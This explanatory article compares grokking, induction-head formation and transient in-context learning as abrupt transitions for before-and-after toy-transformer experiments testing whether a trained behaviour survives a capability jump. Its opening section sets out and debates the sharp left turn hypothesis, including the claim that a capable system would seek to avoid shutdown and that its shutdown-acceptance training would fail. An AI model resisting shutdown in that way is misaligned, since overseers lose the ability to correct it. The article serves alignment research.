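# Induction-head formation and transient in-context learning as alternatives to grokking for before-and-after alignment experiments

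## Measuring alignment before and after a sudden gain in ability

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Much of this effort is training, in which developers reward the behaviour they want, penalize the behaviour they do not, and test the result. These tests measure the system's behaviour at its current level of ability. Some researchers fear that a sudden gain in ability could break alignment that had held until then, and that earlier tests would give no sign of it.

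Training a very small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, is an inexpensive way to study whether alignment survives a sudden gain in ability. Small transformers sometimes change abruptly in what they can do, at points in training that a researcher can find and reproduce. The researcher trains a simple behaviour into the network as a stand-in for alignment, then checks whether it is still there after the abrupt change. The usual choice of change is grokking, a delayed jump from memorizing to generalizing. Researchers could instead use the formation of induction heads, which let a network continue a pattern from earlier in its input, or in-context learning that emerges and then fades.

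### The sharp left turn

In June 2022, Nate Soares predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* that some team would eventually build an AI system whose capabilities generalize far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without specific training for its most skilled feats. He expected the system's alignment to fail at the same time, because it would not generalize along with the capabilities. This is the sharp left turn hypothesis. It does not require the system to redesign itself. Soares had in mind the general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, which humans gained without any control over the design of their own brains.

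The main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection shaped our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives) by giving them hunger, sexual desire and other drives that served that end at the time. Once humans could reason abstractly, they still did not eat and mate for the sake of their genes, and they invented condoms to have sex without reproducing.

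Soares argues that training of almost any sort pushes a system toward general competence, because many different training problems teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking. In his view, no comparably strong force pushes the system to use that competence as its developers wish, and a competent system has reasons to avoid shutdown whatever it is pursuing. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that successfully trains its systems to let certain characters remove them from video games, to refrain from strip-mining in Minecraft, and to answer moral dilemmas correctly. After the left turn, the systems' training against wishful thinking still generalizes, but their training to accept shutdown fails.

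Critics dispute both the analogy with human evolution and the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, argues that human ability took off because culture let people pass on what they had learned. On his account, evolution had applied billions of times more optimization to each individual's learning than to the genome, but before culture that learning was lost when the individual died. Pope sees no similar waste in AI training, and so no reason to expect a similar jump. Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, reviews the contrary claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. On this view, a person can firmly oppose making a super-plague without knowing how to make one, and an AI system could likewise learn such preferences well before the relevant skills. Byrnes thinks much depends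 on how far AI systems will learn and invent on their own, without people checking each step, and is mostly pessimistic.

Ordinary trends in alignment scores do little to test the hypothesis. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models that have become more aligned on several measures as they became more capable, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Soares wrote in 2022 that systems would improve on such measures before the turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test by waiting, a property of his model that Soares admits is inconvenient. Measuring alignment before and after an abrupt change, however small, at least examines the kind of event where the hypothesis predicts danger.

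In August 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues divided the hypothesis into separate claims:

- Capabilities generalize far. The system does well in many new domains without any tuning for them. Two optional additions make the threat worse: capabilities in different domains may all generalize at the same time, and they may do so in a discrete phase transition (an abrupt change of state, as when ice melts) instead of continuously.
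- Alignment techniques that worked earlier fail during this transition.
- Humans cannot intervene, because they do not notice in time or because they notice and cannot make enough progress on alignment before it is too late.

A small experiment mostly bears on the claim that earlier alignment techniques fail, because it can show whether a trained behaviour survives an abrupt change in the network. It cannot show that capabilities will generalize far, since a network that matches pictures to labels performs only that narrow task. It also cannot show that large systems will change abruptly, because the experimenter chose the task for producing abrupt change. It can test little of the claim about human intervention beyond whether there would be warning. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes quantities inside a network,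 called progress measures, that improve smoothly before its behaviour jumps. An experiment could check whether a progress measure gives warning that a trained behaviour is about to fail.

Even for the claim it can test, the experiment leaves out the incentive that Soares expects to defeat alignment training, because a tiny network has no plans and nothing to gain from avoiding shutdown. It would therefore do little to weaken Soares's argument if the trained behaviour survived. A failure would be more informative, because it would mean that an abrupt reorganization of the network can damage trained behaviour even with no contrary goal involved.

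### The basic experiment

Soon after the sharp left turn hypothesis was proposed, Jermyn (2022), in *It matters when the first sharp left turn happens*, suggested studying left turns in weak models by putting them into environments that encourage alignment failure. Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Model organisms of misalignment*, made a broader case for building small, deliberate examples of alignment failure. In their account, the most artificial demonstrations prove only that a behaviour is possible, while the most realistic, where the failure appears even though developers are trying to prevent it, are evidence about how likely it is. An experiment on a toy transformer is close to the artificial end of this range.

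The experiment has three parts. The *host transition* is an abrupt change during training, and the researcher takes measurements before and after it. The *planted property* is a behaviour or constraint that the researcher trains into the network as a stand-in for alignment. The *control run* is a matched training run in which the researcher blocks, delays or removes the host transition.

Suppose a network learns to give the right label for each symbol it sees. The researcher also trains it to output "stop" whenever a certain warning symbol appears in the input. That rule is the planted property, and its score is the share of warned inputs on which the network outputs "stop". The researcher records the score, continues training until the host transition is over, and records it again. Say it falls from 99% to 60%. This looks like damage from the transition, but networks often lose old behaviours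 simply because training goes on. So the researcher gives the control run the same amount of training and finds a fall from 99% to 90%. The estimate to report is

effect = (after − before, host run) − (after − before, control run)

which in this invented case is −39 − (−9), or −30 percentage points.

The researcher needs separate scores for familiar inputs and for those the network has only just become able to handle, because a planted property can fail in two ways. The network can lose the property, in which case "stop" disappears even on familiar inputs. The property can also fail to extend, in which case the network still stops on familiar inputs but ignores the warning on newly solvable ones. Soares's prediction is mainly about failure to extend.

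### Transformers and their training

A transformer takes in a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, pieces of words or, in small experiments, pictures and labels. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*, and converts the result into a probability for each possible next token. The language model GPT-3 has 96 layers. Researchers who want to understand every part of a network often use one with only one or two layers.

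The layers pass information to one another through the *residual stream*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a running sum at each position in the sequence. The sum starts as the token's own vector, and every layer reads from it and adds its output back in. All the layers share the stream's limited width, which is hundreds of numbers in some small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A planted property and a new ability may therefore compete for room.

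An *attention head* moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel and add up their results. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, the head's output at position i is

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Here A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j, and for each i these weights sum to 1. The matrix W_V determines what information is read from the source position, and W_O determines how it is written to the destination. Where a head attends is thus separate from what it copies. Most transformers also contain MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each position separately, but the simplest toy models omit them.

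Some abilities need more than one layer, so training a one-layer network is a crude way to block a transition. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, found that induction heads never form in ordinary one-layer transformers. A one-layer network could serve as a control run, but they point out that it may differ from a deeper one in many other ways.

Each step of training slightly adjusts the network's *weights*, the numbers in its matrices, to lower the *training loss*. This loss is the average penalty for wrong or unsure predictions on the training examples. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. It is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. The *test loss* is the average penalty on examples held out of training. When the training loss is low and the test loss is high,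 the network has fitted its training examples without learning a rule that covers new ones.

A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Before-and-after measurement requires enough checkpoints around the transition. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 for their large models, and they caution that with so few, two changes appearing together is weaker evidence of a link.

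*Weight decay* shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step, which biases training toward solutions with small weights. In the main grokking experiment of Nanda and colleagues, it shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. At that rate, a weight that the training examples no longer reinforce would fall to about 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. Their network took around 10,000 steps to generalize, so a planted property could fade long before grokking occurred unless training continued to reinforce it. Simply removing weight decay may not work, because grokking did not occur in their set-up without regularization, the family of methods that includes weight decay.

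### In-context and in-weights learning

Two of the candidate transitions involve a change in where the network gets its answers. For example, an input might pair X with 0 and Y with 1, then end with X as the query. A network can output 0 by using these pairs. This is *in-context learning* (ICL), which means using information in the input to do a task without changing the weights. Now suppose X was paired with 1 and Y with 0 throughout training. A network that relies on the associations stored in its weights would output 1, regardless of the pairs in the input. This is *in-weights learning* (IWL). If training had always paired X with 0, both strategies would output 0, and the output would not reveal which one the network had used.

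Researchers get around this by training on sequences that either strategy can solve and testing on sequences that only one can. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images of handwritten characters, with a fixed label for each character. To test for ICL, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters, neither of which had either label in training. Stored associations don't help here, and guessing scores 50%. To test for IWL, they kept the trained labels but removed every example of the queried character from the context, so the answer had to come from the weights.

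In-context and in-weights learning are not as separate as these tests suggest. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz et al., 2025) reports a hybrid called *context-constrained in-weights learning* (CIWL), in which the network picks whichever label in the context its weights associate with the query. In the swapped example, where the context pairs X with 0 but training paired it with 1, CIWL and pure IWL both output 1. Removing the label 1 from the context distinguishes them, because pure IWL still outputs 1 while CIWL has to guess.

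Training data influences which strategy a network adopts. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, 2022) reports that in-context learning (ICL) emerges when items come in bursts and when there are many rare classes. It also reports that ICL and in-weights learning (IWL) can coexist when a few classes are very common and most are rare, as with words in natural language. Work on language models often uses a broader measure of ICL. Olsson and colleagues compare a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th, and count a larger drop as more ICL.

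This affects which property to plant. The "stop" rule from the earlier example is an association in the weights. A transition that makes the network rely more on its context might reduce the rule's effect on the output even if the association stayed intact.

### Three candidate transitions

In *grokking*, a network begins to generalize to unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. Nanda and colleagues trained networks to add numbers modulo 113, a kind of clock arithmetic, and test accuracy stayed low long after training accuracy reached 100%.

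An *induction head* is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Olsson and colleagues saw these heads form abruptly in language models with more than one layer, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, just as in-context learning sharply improved.

*Transient ICL* is in-context learning that emerges during training and is later replaced by another strategy while the training loss keeps falling. Singh and colleagues (2023) call it, in a sense, the opposite of grokking, because the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one.

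Four criteria matter in choosing among grokking, induction-head formation and transient in-context learning. The first is how much researchers know about the mechanism behind the change. The second is how much computing and labour it takes to produce the transition, repeat it and run the controls. The third is how closely the network, data and training resemble those of actual language models. The fourth is how closely the change itself resembles the way language models gain capabilities.

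## Grokking, the usual choice

A team at OpenAI first reported grokking in 2022, in small transformers learning modular arithmetic. Grokking is appealing for before-and-after experiments in large part because Nanda and colleagues worked out in detail how a network trained on one task, addition modulo 113, computes its answers.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. Sums of 113 or more wrap around, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign and has to output the answer. It is a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons.

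There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113). Nanda and colleagues trained on a random 30% of them and tested on the rest. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) uses the same split, which gives about 3,830 training pairs and 8,939 test pairs. Each training step covers the whole training set, so one step is one *epoch*. The researchers trained the network for 40,000 epochs with each of five *seeds*, which fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights. The network grokked each time, at roughly epoch 10,000. A replication, *Grokking on modular addition*, took about 21 minutes on a graphics processor, or about three hours without one.

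### How the trained network adds

The network turns numbers into angles, so that adding two numbers becomes a matter of adding two rotations. It does this at several *frequencies*. At frequency k, the number a corresponds to the angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Counting from 0 up to 113 then makes exactly k full turns and ends at the starting point, as modular addition requires. The computation has four steps:

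1. The embedding, which gives each token its starting vector, represents a by cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. Writing α for the angle of a and β for the angle of b:

   cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

   sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w_k(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.
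4. The network adds these scores across its frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high as the correct one. For 50 + 80 at frequency 14, the correct answer 17 scores 1, but the wrong answers 9 and 25 both score 0.998. At frequency 35, those two wrong answers score −0.990. Adding the scores from both frequencies gives 2 for the correct answer and about 0.01 for each wrong one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

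They checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. If the account is right, the output should depend on only ten directions in the MLP block's activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Removing them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Networks trained from four other seeds learned the same algorithm, but each used its own set of three or four frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes such features to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which chance advantages in the starting weights influence which features grow. So an experimenter has to identify the frequencies again for every run.

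### Gradual change behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final frequencies, they could use two progress measures to track how far the algorithm had developed at earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the final frequencies remain in the network's output, so it falls as the rotation algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorized answers.

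During *memorization*, up to about epoch 1,400, the network fits the training pairs without using the final frequencies. Excluded loss falls with training loss, while restricted loss stays high. *Circuit formation* lasts from about epoch 1,400 to 9,400. Training and test loss barely move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, so the network is already replacing its memorized answers with the rotation algorithm. During *cleanup*, which lasts until about epoch 14,000, the network removes what remains of the memorized solution. Test loss suddenly drops only in this phase. In the other four runs, memorization also ended near epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

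Weight decay appears to drive the change. After the network has memorized the training pairs, the training loss gives it little reason to change, but weight decay still favours any solution that needs smaller weights. Memorizing takes more weight with every extra pair, whereas the rotation algorithm costs the same for any number of pairs. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this idea into a theory with a critical dataset size, above which the generalizing solution is the cheaper one. The theory also covers the reverse change: a network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalize if it trains further on too small a dataset. (In transient ICL weight decay has the opposite effect, helping to preserve in-context learning that would otherwise fade.)

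The three phases affect when a researcher should take the "before" measurement. A checkpoint near epoch 1,400 is better than one at epoch 9,000, when the network still fails on new pairs but most of the internal change has already happened. Further checkpoints throughout circuit formation and cleanup would help explain the loss of a planted property. If the property weakened during circuit formation, the growing algorithm may have displaced it. If it held until cleanup and then failed, weight decay may have removed it along with the memorized answers.

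### Test sets and control runs

Because the task has so few inputs, a researcher can test the network on all of them. The split also provides the two scores that a before-and-after experiment needs. If the researcher trains the network on the "stop" rule from the earlier example using only the 3,830 training pairs, the score on those pairs shows whether the network has lost the rule, and the score on the other 8,939 shows whether the rule extends to sums the network has only just learned to solve.

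The simplest control run has no weight decay. If the planted property survives that run, it could be because grokking never happened or because nothing was shrinking the weights that hold the property. Other kinds of regularization can help separate these explanations. Nanda and colleagues also got grokking with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons during training, so a researcher could use it to test whether the property still degrades when grokking happens without weight decay.

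Changing the share of pairs used for training gives two more controls. With 60% or more, the network generalizes immediately. With 10% or 20%, it had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Both controls keep weight decay the same but change the amount of training data.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) found a closer match in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, using half of all pairs. In a random split, 3 + 5 may be in the training set while 5 + 3 is in the test set. When they kept all such mirrored pairs on the same side of the split, with the same architecture, training settings and number of training pairs, the network did not grok in any of ten runs. This is probably because a random split covers about 75% of the sums in at least one order, while the mirrored split covers only 50%. The mirrored split is an attractive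 control for a before-and-after experiment because the two runs differ only in which pairs they train on.

In the same experiment, a few frequencies grew somewhat larger than the rest even in the runs that never grokked, though much less than in a run that did. A researcher using only this growth as a progress measure might wrongly expect those runs to grok.

Another option is to change the architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* proposes designs meant to skip the long memorization phase, for example by forcing the network to combine its two inputs without regard to order. A control run would then gain the same ability without the delay, but its architecture would differ from that of the grokking run.

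### How easily grokking fails to happen

Tian and colleagues explain their result with *low-loss regions*, the sets of weight settings that give a small loss on a given set of examples. The training pairs define one region and the test pairs another, and the two overlap only partly. In their account, a network groks when training first takes it into the part that fits only the training pairs, and later into the overlap. With enough training data, the two regions nearly coincide, so a network that fits the training pairs generalizes at once. They conclude that grokking is a sign of too little training data rather than of a hidden ability in the network.

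The conclusion about data is better supported than the geometric explanation for it. Nobody can measure these regions directly, so Tian and colleagues trained networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and counted the outcomes. As the dataset grew, fewer networks only memorized and more generalized straight away. That fits their account, but it also fits simpler ones in which more data makes memorizing harder. No network grokked in their main set of runs, which used a different arithmetic task.

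Nanda and colleagues had already found that scarce data matters on three other small tasks. When they generated fresh examples at every step, training loss and test loss fell together, without grokking. The loss still dropped sharply, and on one task, predicting repeated sequences, the drop came from induction heads forming. Scarce data is therefore necessary for the delay in grokking but not for an abrupt change in ability. An experimenter who only needs the abrupt change can do without the long period of overfitting.

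Even where grokking is possible, it may not happen in every run. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained an 11,856-parameter transformer on arithmetic with moduli of 10 or less, and counted a run as grokking if it reached 70% accuracy on unseen examples. On addition modulo 10, 20% of runs grokked without weight decay, 90% with weight decay of 0.1, and none with 1.0. Nanda and colleagues used 1.0 successfully in their larger network, so a weight decay that works for one network can fail for another.

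Ootani also varied the number of processor threads, which changes the order in which the computer adds numbers and therefore how it rounds them. With the same seeds and training data, switching from one thread to four changed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, although the number of successes rose only from 74 to 81. Switching from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes, again with almost no effect on the total number of successes. In a before-and-after experiment, a host run and a control run could therefore differ because of rounding alone, and only an average over many seeds would show the real effect.

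The standard set-up may be less fragile than these figures suggest. All five runs by Nanda and colleagues grokked, and Ootani leaves open whether rounding matters as much in larger networks, where its effects may average out. Ootani's networks lacked the circular arrangement of numbers in the embedding that Nanda and colleagues found. An experimenter who makes the model even smaller could therefore lose the well-understood end state that makes grokking attractive.

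Generalization may also be temporary. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a small non-transformer network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, without weight decay, for ten million steps. Test accuracy peaked at around one million steps and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With some weight decay, the fall was very slight. They saw a similar collapse in a transformer trained on modular addition for far longer than usual. They call this "anti-grokking", but Tian and colleagues use the same name for runs that never generalize.

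Prakash and Martin found a warning sign in the weights that needs no test data. They shuffled the entries of each weight matrix, which should leave only noise, and looked for values too large to be noise. In the digit network they found none before the collapse and several after it. An experimenter could use this check to time the "after" measurement, which should come after cleanup but before any collapse. Otherwise, damage from the collapse could be mistaken for damage from grokking.

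### Does anything similar happen in language models?

The standard set-up differs from language-model training in ways that matter for a planted property. The network sees the same 3,830 pairs up to 40,000 times, while a language model sees most of its training text about once. The network also learns one narrow skill, and it improves on the test pairs when its training loss is already close to zero. At that point the training examples barely correct it, so weight decay has an unusually large influence. A language model's training loss never gets close to zero, and new text keeps reinforcing some behaviours and weakening others. Nanda and colleagues also note that their progress measures took a lot of manual work, apply only to this task, and cannot predict when the jump will come.

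In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for similar delays in OLMoE, a *mixture-of-experts* language model with 7 billion parameters. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for any token. Using ten checkpoints, the researchers treated a piece of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. They then matched groups of memorized text with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, code, common sense and science. Performance on the questions improved only after the loss on the matching text had levelled off, and the delay was longer for text memorized later. There was no single moment of grokking for the whole model.

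They also proposed a progress measure. For each text, they listed the experts the model used in each layer, then counted the changes needed to turn one text's list into another's. The lists became more alike after the loss had levelled off. In all four areas, the number of changes correlated with benchmark accuracy at −0.93 to −0.98, while training loss was a much less reliable guide. But there were at most ten checkpoints, and any two quantities that change steadily over training will correlate strongly, so this is weak evidence that the measure could give advance warning.

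"Memorized" is also a loose term here. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the loss on a text can settle before the model has reached that text in training, which is already a form of generalization. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) point out that Li and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions before testing it, so pretraining alone may not explain the delays. They add that Li and colleagues had no equivalent of the test set in ordinary grokking, which contains unseen examples of the same task.

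Muckatira and colleagues ran such a test using grammar. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters on web text and asked them to choose between two sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. For each pair, they checked whether the short phrase containing the difference appeared word for word in the training text. On five kinds of grammar, the models reached 80% accuracy later on pairs with unfamiliar phrases than on pairs with familiar ones. A sixth kind showed no delay, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. Random divisions of the same pairs rarely produced delays as long, so the delays are unlikely to be chance. They could still reflect differences in difficulty, because phrases that appear in the training text tend to be more common and may be easier for other reasons.

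The delays in both studies are much less dramatic than the jump in modular addition, and they occur at different times for different skills. A researcher using one as a host transition would have to pick a single skill and find when it began to generalize, while the model's other abilities were changing on different schedules.

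## How induction heads form in small synthetic tasks

Induction heads can form abruptly, without the long delay seen in grokking. In small synthetic tasks, researchers have traced this change to a few parts of the network that depend on one another.

### The two-head circuit

Take a sequence that contains A followed by B and, some tokens later, ends with A again. The *induction circuit* (a circuit is a set of parts in a network that together do one job) predicts B. It uses two attention heads in different layers:

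1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* at B's position attends to the position just before it and writes A's identity into B's residual stream. That position now holds two pieces of information: its own token is B, and the token before it was A.
2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final A searches for a position where the stored previous token is A. It matches B's position.
3. The induction head copies B from that position to the output.

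The same steps work on a list of pairs. In the sequence "X 0 Y 1 X", the position of 0 stores the fact that X came before it, so the circuit outputs 0. The circuit doesn't use the meaning of X or 0, so it also works on tokens that never appeared together in training.

In a transformer with only one attention layer, a head at the final A can find the earlier A, but copying from there gives A again. B's position contains nothing that links it to A, because there is no earlier layer to put that information there. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if the product of its number of heads, embedding dimension and bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to the input length. A two-layer transformer can do it with a fixed number of heads and a fixed embedding dimension,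 and its precision need only grow with the logarithm of the length.

In their proof, Alice holds a list of bits and Bob holds a position in that list. If a small one-layer transformer could do the induction task, Alice could compress her share of the attention calculation into a short message, and Bob could use it to recover the bit at his position. That is impossible, because a message that lets Bob recover the bit at any position must be at least as long as the list. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the positive result for two layers to circuits that match several preceding tokens instead of one.

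The bound is weak for short inputs. With five-token sequences, even a very small network is far larger than the theorem requires. A researcher who plans to use a one-layer model as a control should therefore check that it fails on the task.

### A sudden change in a five-token task

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how the induction circuit forms in a deliberately simple task. Each sequence had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again as the query. The network had to give that character's label. There were 50 characters, with one picture of each, and five labels.

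The researchers reshuffled the labels for every sequence, so a character might go with 0 in one sequence and 3 in the next. Fixed associations between characters and labels were therefore useless, and the network had to either read the answer from the context or memorize each of the 78,400 training sequences. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP blocks, and a 64-dimensional residual stream.

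Guessing among all five labels would give a loss of log 5, or about 1.61. The network's loss soon fell below that, then plateaued at log 2, or about 0.69. The network had learned to give roughly equal probability to the two labels in the context, but not which one went with the query, so its accuracy was about 50%. Then the loss dropped suddenly to near zero and accuracy rose to 99.99%. The new ability carried over to 100 characters the network had never seen, and to pairs of labels that had never appeared together in training.

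To track the circuit, Singh and colleagues measured each second-layer head's attention from the query to the correct label, minus its attention to the wrong one. This *induction strength* rose as the loss fell. A standard run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, compared with about three hours for grokking without a graphics processor.

The task is awkward for a before-and-after experiment because, unlike modular addition, it provides no set of familiar inputs, since almost every sequence becomes solvable at the same moment. A researcher could create familiar inputs by including some sequences in which both labels are the same. The network should be able to answer those on the plateau because it only has to repeat a label from the context. The researcher could then train the "stop" rule from the earlier example on those sequences alone and test it on the ordinary ones after the transition.

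The finished circuit was highly redundant, with all eight second-layer heads behaving to some extent like induction heads. The network reached about 98% accuracy when the researchers kept only the strongest of these, Head 3, and about the same when they switched off only Head 3. Removing any other single head made almost no difference. Three first-layer heads acted as previous-token heads. Two of them each fed several induction heads, and the third fed only Head 3. A researcher who deletes heads one at a time and checks whether a planted property is damaged could therefore miss the heads that support it.

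### Clamping parts of the circuit

A progress measure tracks one part of a network during ordinary training, while every other part is also changing, so it cannot show whether one part is delaying another. Singh and colleagues tested for such delays with *clamping*, which replaces part of the computation with its ideal result throughout training and lets the network learn the rest. For example, they made a first-layer head attend only to the previous token from the first training step.

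They tried several clamps:

- With only the previous-token attention fixed, the loss still had a plateau and a sudden drop, much as before.
- With the whole first-layer job fixed (attending to the previous token and copying it forward), the drop was still sudden but took a little over a third as long.
- With the final copying step fixed, there was a short plateau and then a quick drop.
- With all the matching fixed, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label to the output, the loss fell along a smooth exponential curve with no plateau.
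- With the first layer and the copying both fixed, so that only the second-layer match was left to learn, the curve was also close to exponential.

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden change: the previous-token step in the first layer, the match in the second layer, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as the easy part.

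The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave misleading results. Networks with different starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream. When the researchers gave a new network an already trained first layer, its second layer learned much faster if that first layer came from a run with the same starting weights as the new network.

### Why parts that grow smoothly give a sudden drop

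Singh and colleagues explain the plateau with a toy model in which success depends on a product. Their version uses vectors, but single numbers show the idea. Let a, b and c stand for the three subcircuits, and let each have a target of 1. The loss is

L = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent then increases a at the rate (1 − abc)bc, and it increases b and c in the same way. How fast each part learns depends on how far the other two have got. Suppose all three start at 0.1 and grow together:

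| Value of each part | Product abc | Loss | Rate of growth of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.010 |
| 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.473 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 | 0.219 |
| 0.7 | 0.343 | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 | 0.220 |

Going from 0.1 to 0.5 takes about 8.1 units of time, and the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 takes another 1.4 units, and the loss falls to 0.04. On a graph this looks like a long plateau followed by a sudden drop, although the same equation governs the whole run.

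Clamping b and c at 1 removes the plateau. The growth rate of a is then 1 − a, which is highest at the start, and a goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in about 2.2 units of time. With only c clamped, a and b take about 3.0 units to cover the same range.

If all three parts start at zero, nothing grows, because each part's growth rate has the other two as factors. Singh and colleagues proved that this point is a *saddle point*, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. When three parts move a small distance ε from zero in a direction that lowers the loss, the loss falls in proportion to ε³. With two parts, it falls in proportion to ε², which is larger when ε is small. Circuits with more interacting parts should therefore have longer plateaus.

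The toy model leaves out most of what happens in a transformer. The best evidence for it is that clamping has the same effect in the real network, where fixing all but one subcircuit gave a smooth curve in both cases the researchers tried. They did not report a run in which only the first-layer step was left to learn.

The toy model also suggests that tracking one component may give only limited early warning. In ordinary training, a measure of how closely *a* alone matches its target also jumps, because *a* grows slowly until *b* and *c* have grown too. In the real network, a progress measure for copying changed suddenly, even though the network learned copying smoothly in isolation. Measures of attention patterns may do better. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, found that attention patterns in shallow transformers trained on algorithmic tasks improve during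 the plateau, before the loss drops. Intervening directly on attention changed how long the plateau lasted.

They also found that networks on a plateau tend to produce repetitive output, and that the internal vectors for different tokens become nearly parallel. A planted property might therefore score badly in a "before" measurement taken on the plateau simply because the network barely distinguishes one token from another, and then appear to improve when the transition makes tokens easier to distinguish. Before the transition starts, a researcher should check that the property is working well.

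### What moves the transition

Singh and colleagues delayed the transition by adding either characters or labels. Clamping showed that the two changes act on different subcircuits. More characters slowed the match but not the copying, and more labels did the opposite. This makes sense because the network has to tell more characters apart in the first case and reproduce more labels in the second.

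A longer context also delays the transition. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on a similar labelling task. They proved that, under idealized conditions, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways, regardless of model size. In their experiments, only three of these grew large, corresponding to the previous-token step, the match and the copying. When they allowed only those three to change, the circuit formed slightly sooner.

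Muşat and colleagues then proved that, for long contexts, the time until the circuit forms grows roughly with the square of the number of pairs in the context. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that the input vectors are at right angles to one another, but their simulations of the three-part model followed the same pattern.

They also proved that the parts form in a fixed order, starting from the output. At first, attention spreads evenly over the context and returns an average of everything in it. This average contains a little of the correct label, so copying it to the output already helps. Once the model does this, attending more to the correct label improves its predictions further, so the second layer starts learning to find that label. It can do so because the untrained first layer already passes each label some information about the item before it, though this information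 is weak and becomes weaker as the context grows. Once copying and matching are in place, the previous-token step receives a strong training signal and forms quickly.

In these tasks the network has no useful associations to store. Ordinary text contains many, and a network that can answer from its weights has less to gain from an induction head. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, calculated how much less. In their task, common tokens usually have a fixed partner, while rare tokens can only be answered from the context. The in-weights circuit forms first. Once it has, it multiplies the training signal for the induction circuit by roughly

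r + (1 − r)v

Here r is the share of queries about rare tokens, and v is the share of common-token queries where the answer differs from the usual partner. If both are 10%, the result is 0.19, so the induction circuit receives about a fifth of the signal it would get without the competition. Burstiness increases the signal, which roughly doubles if the relevant pair appears twice in a long context instead of once.

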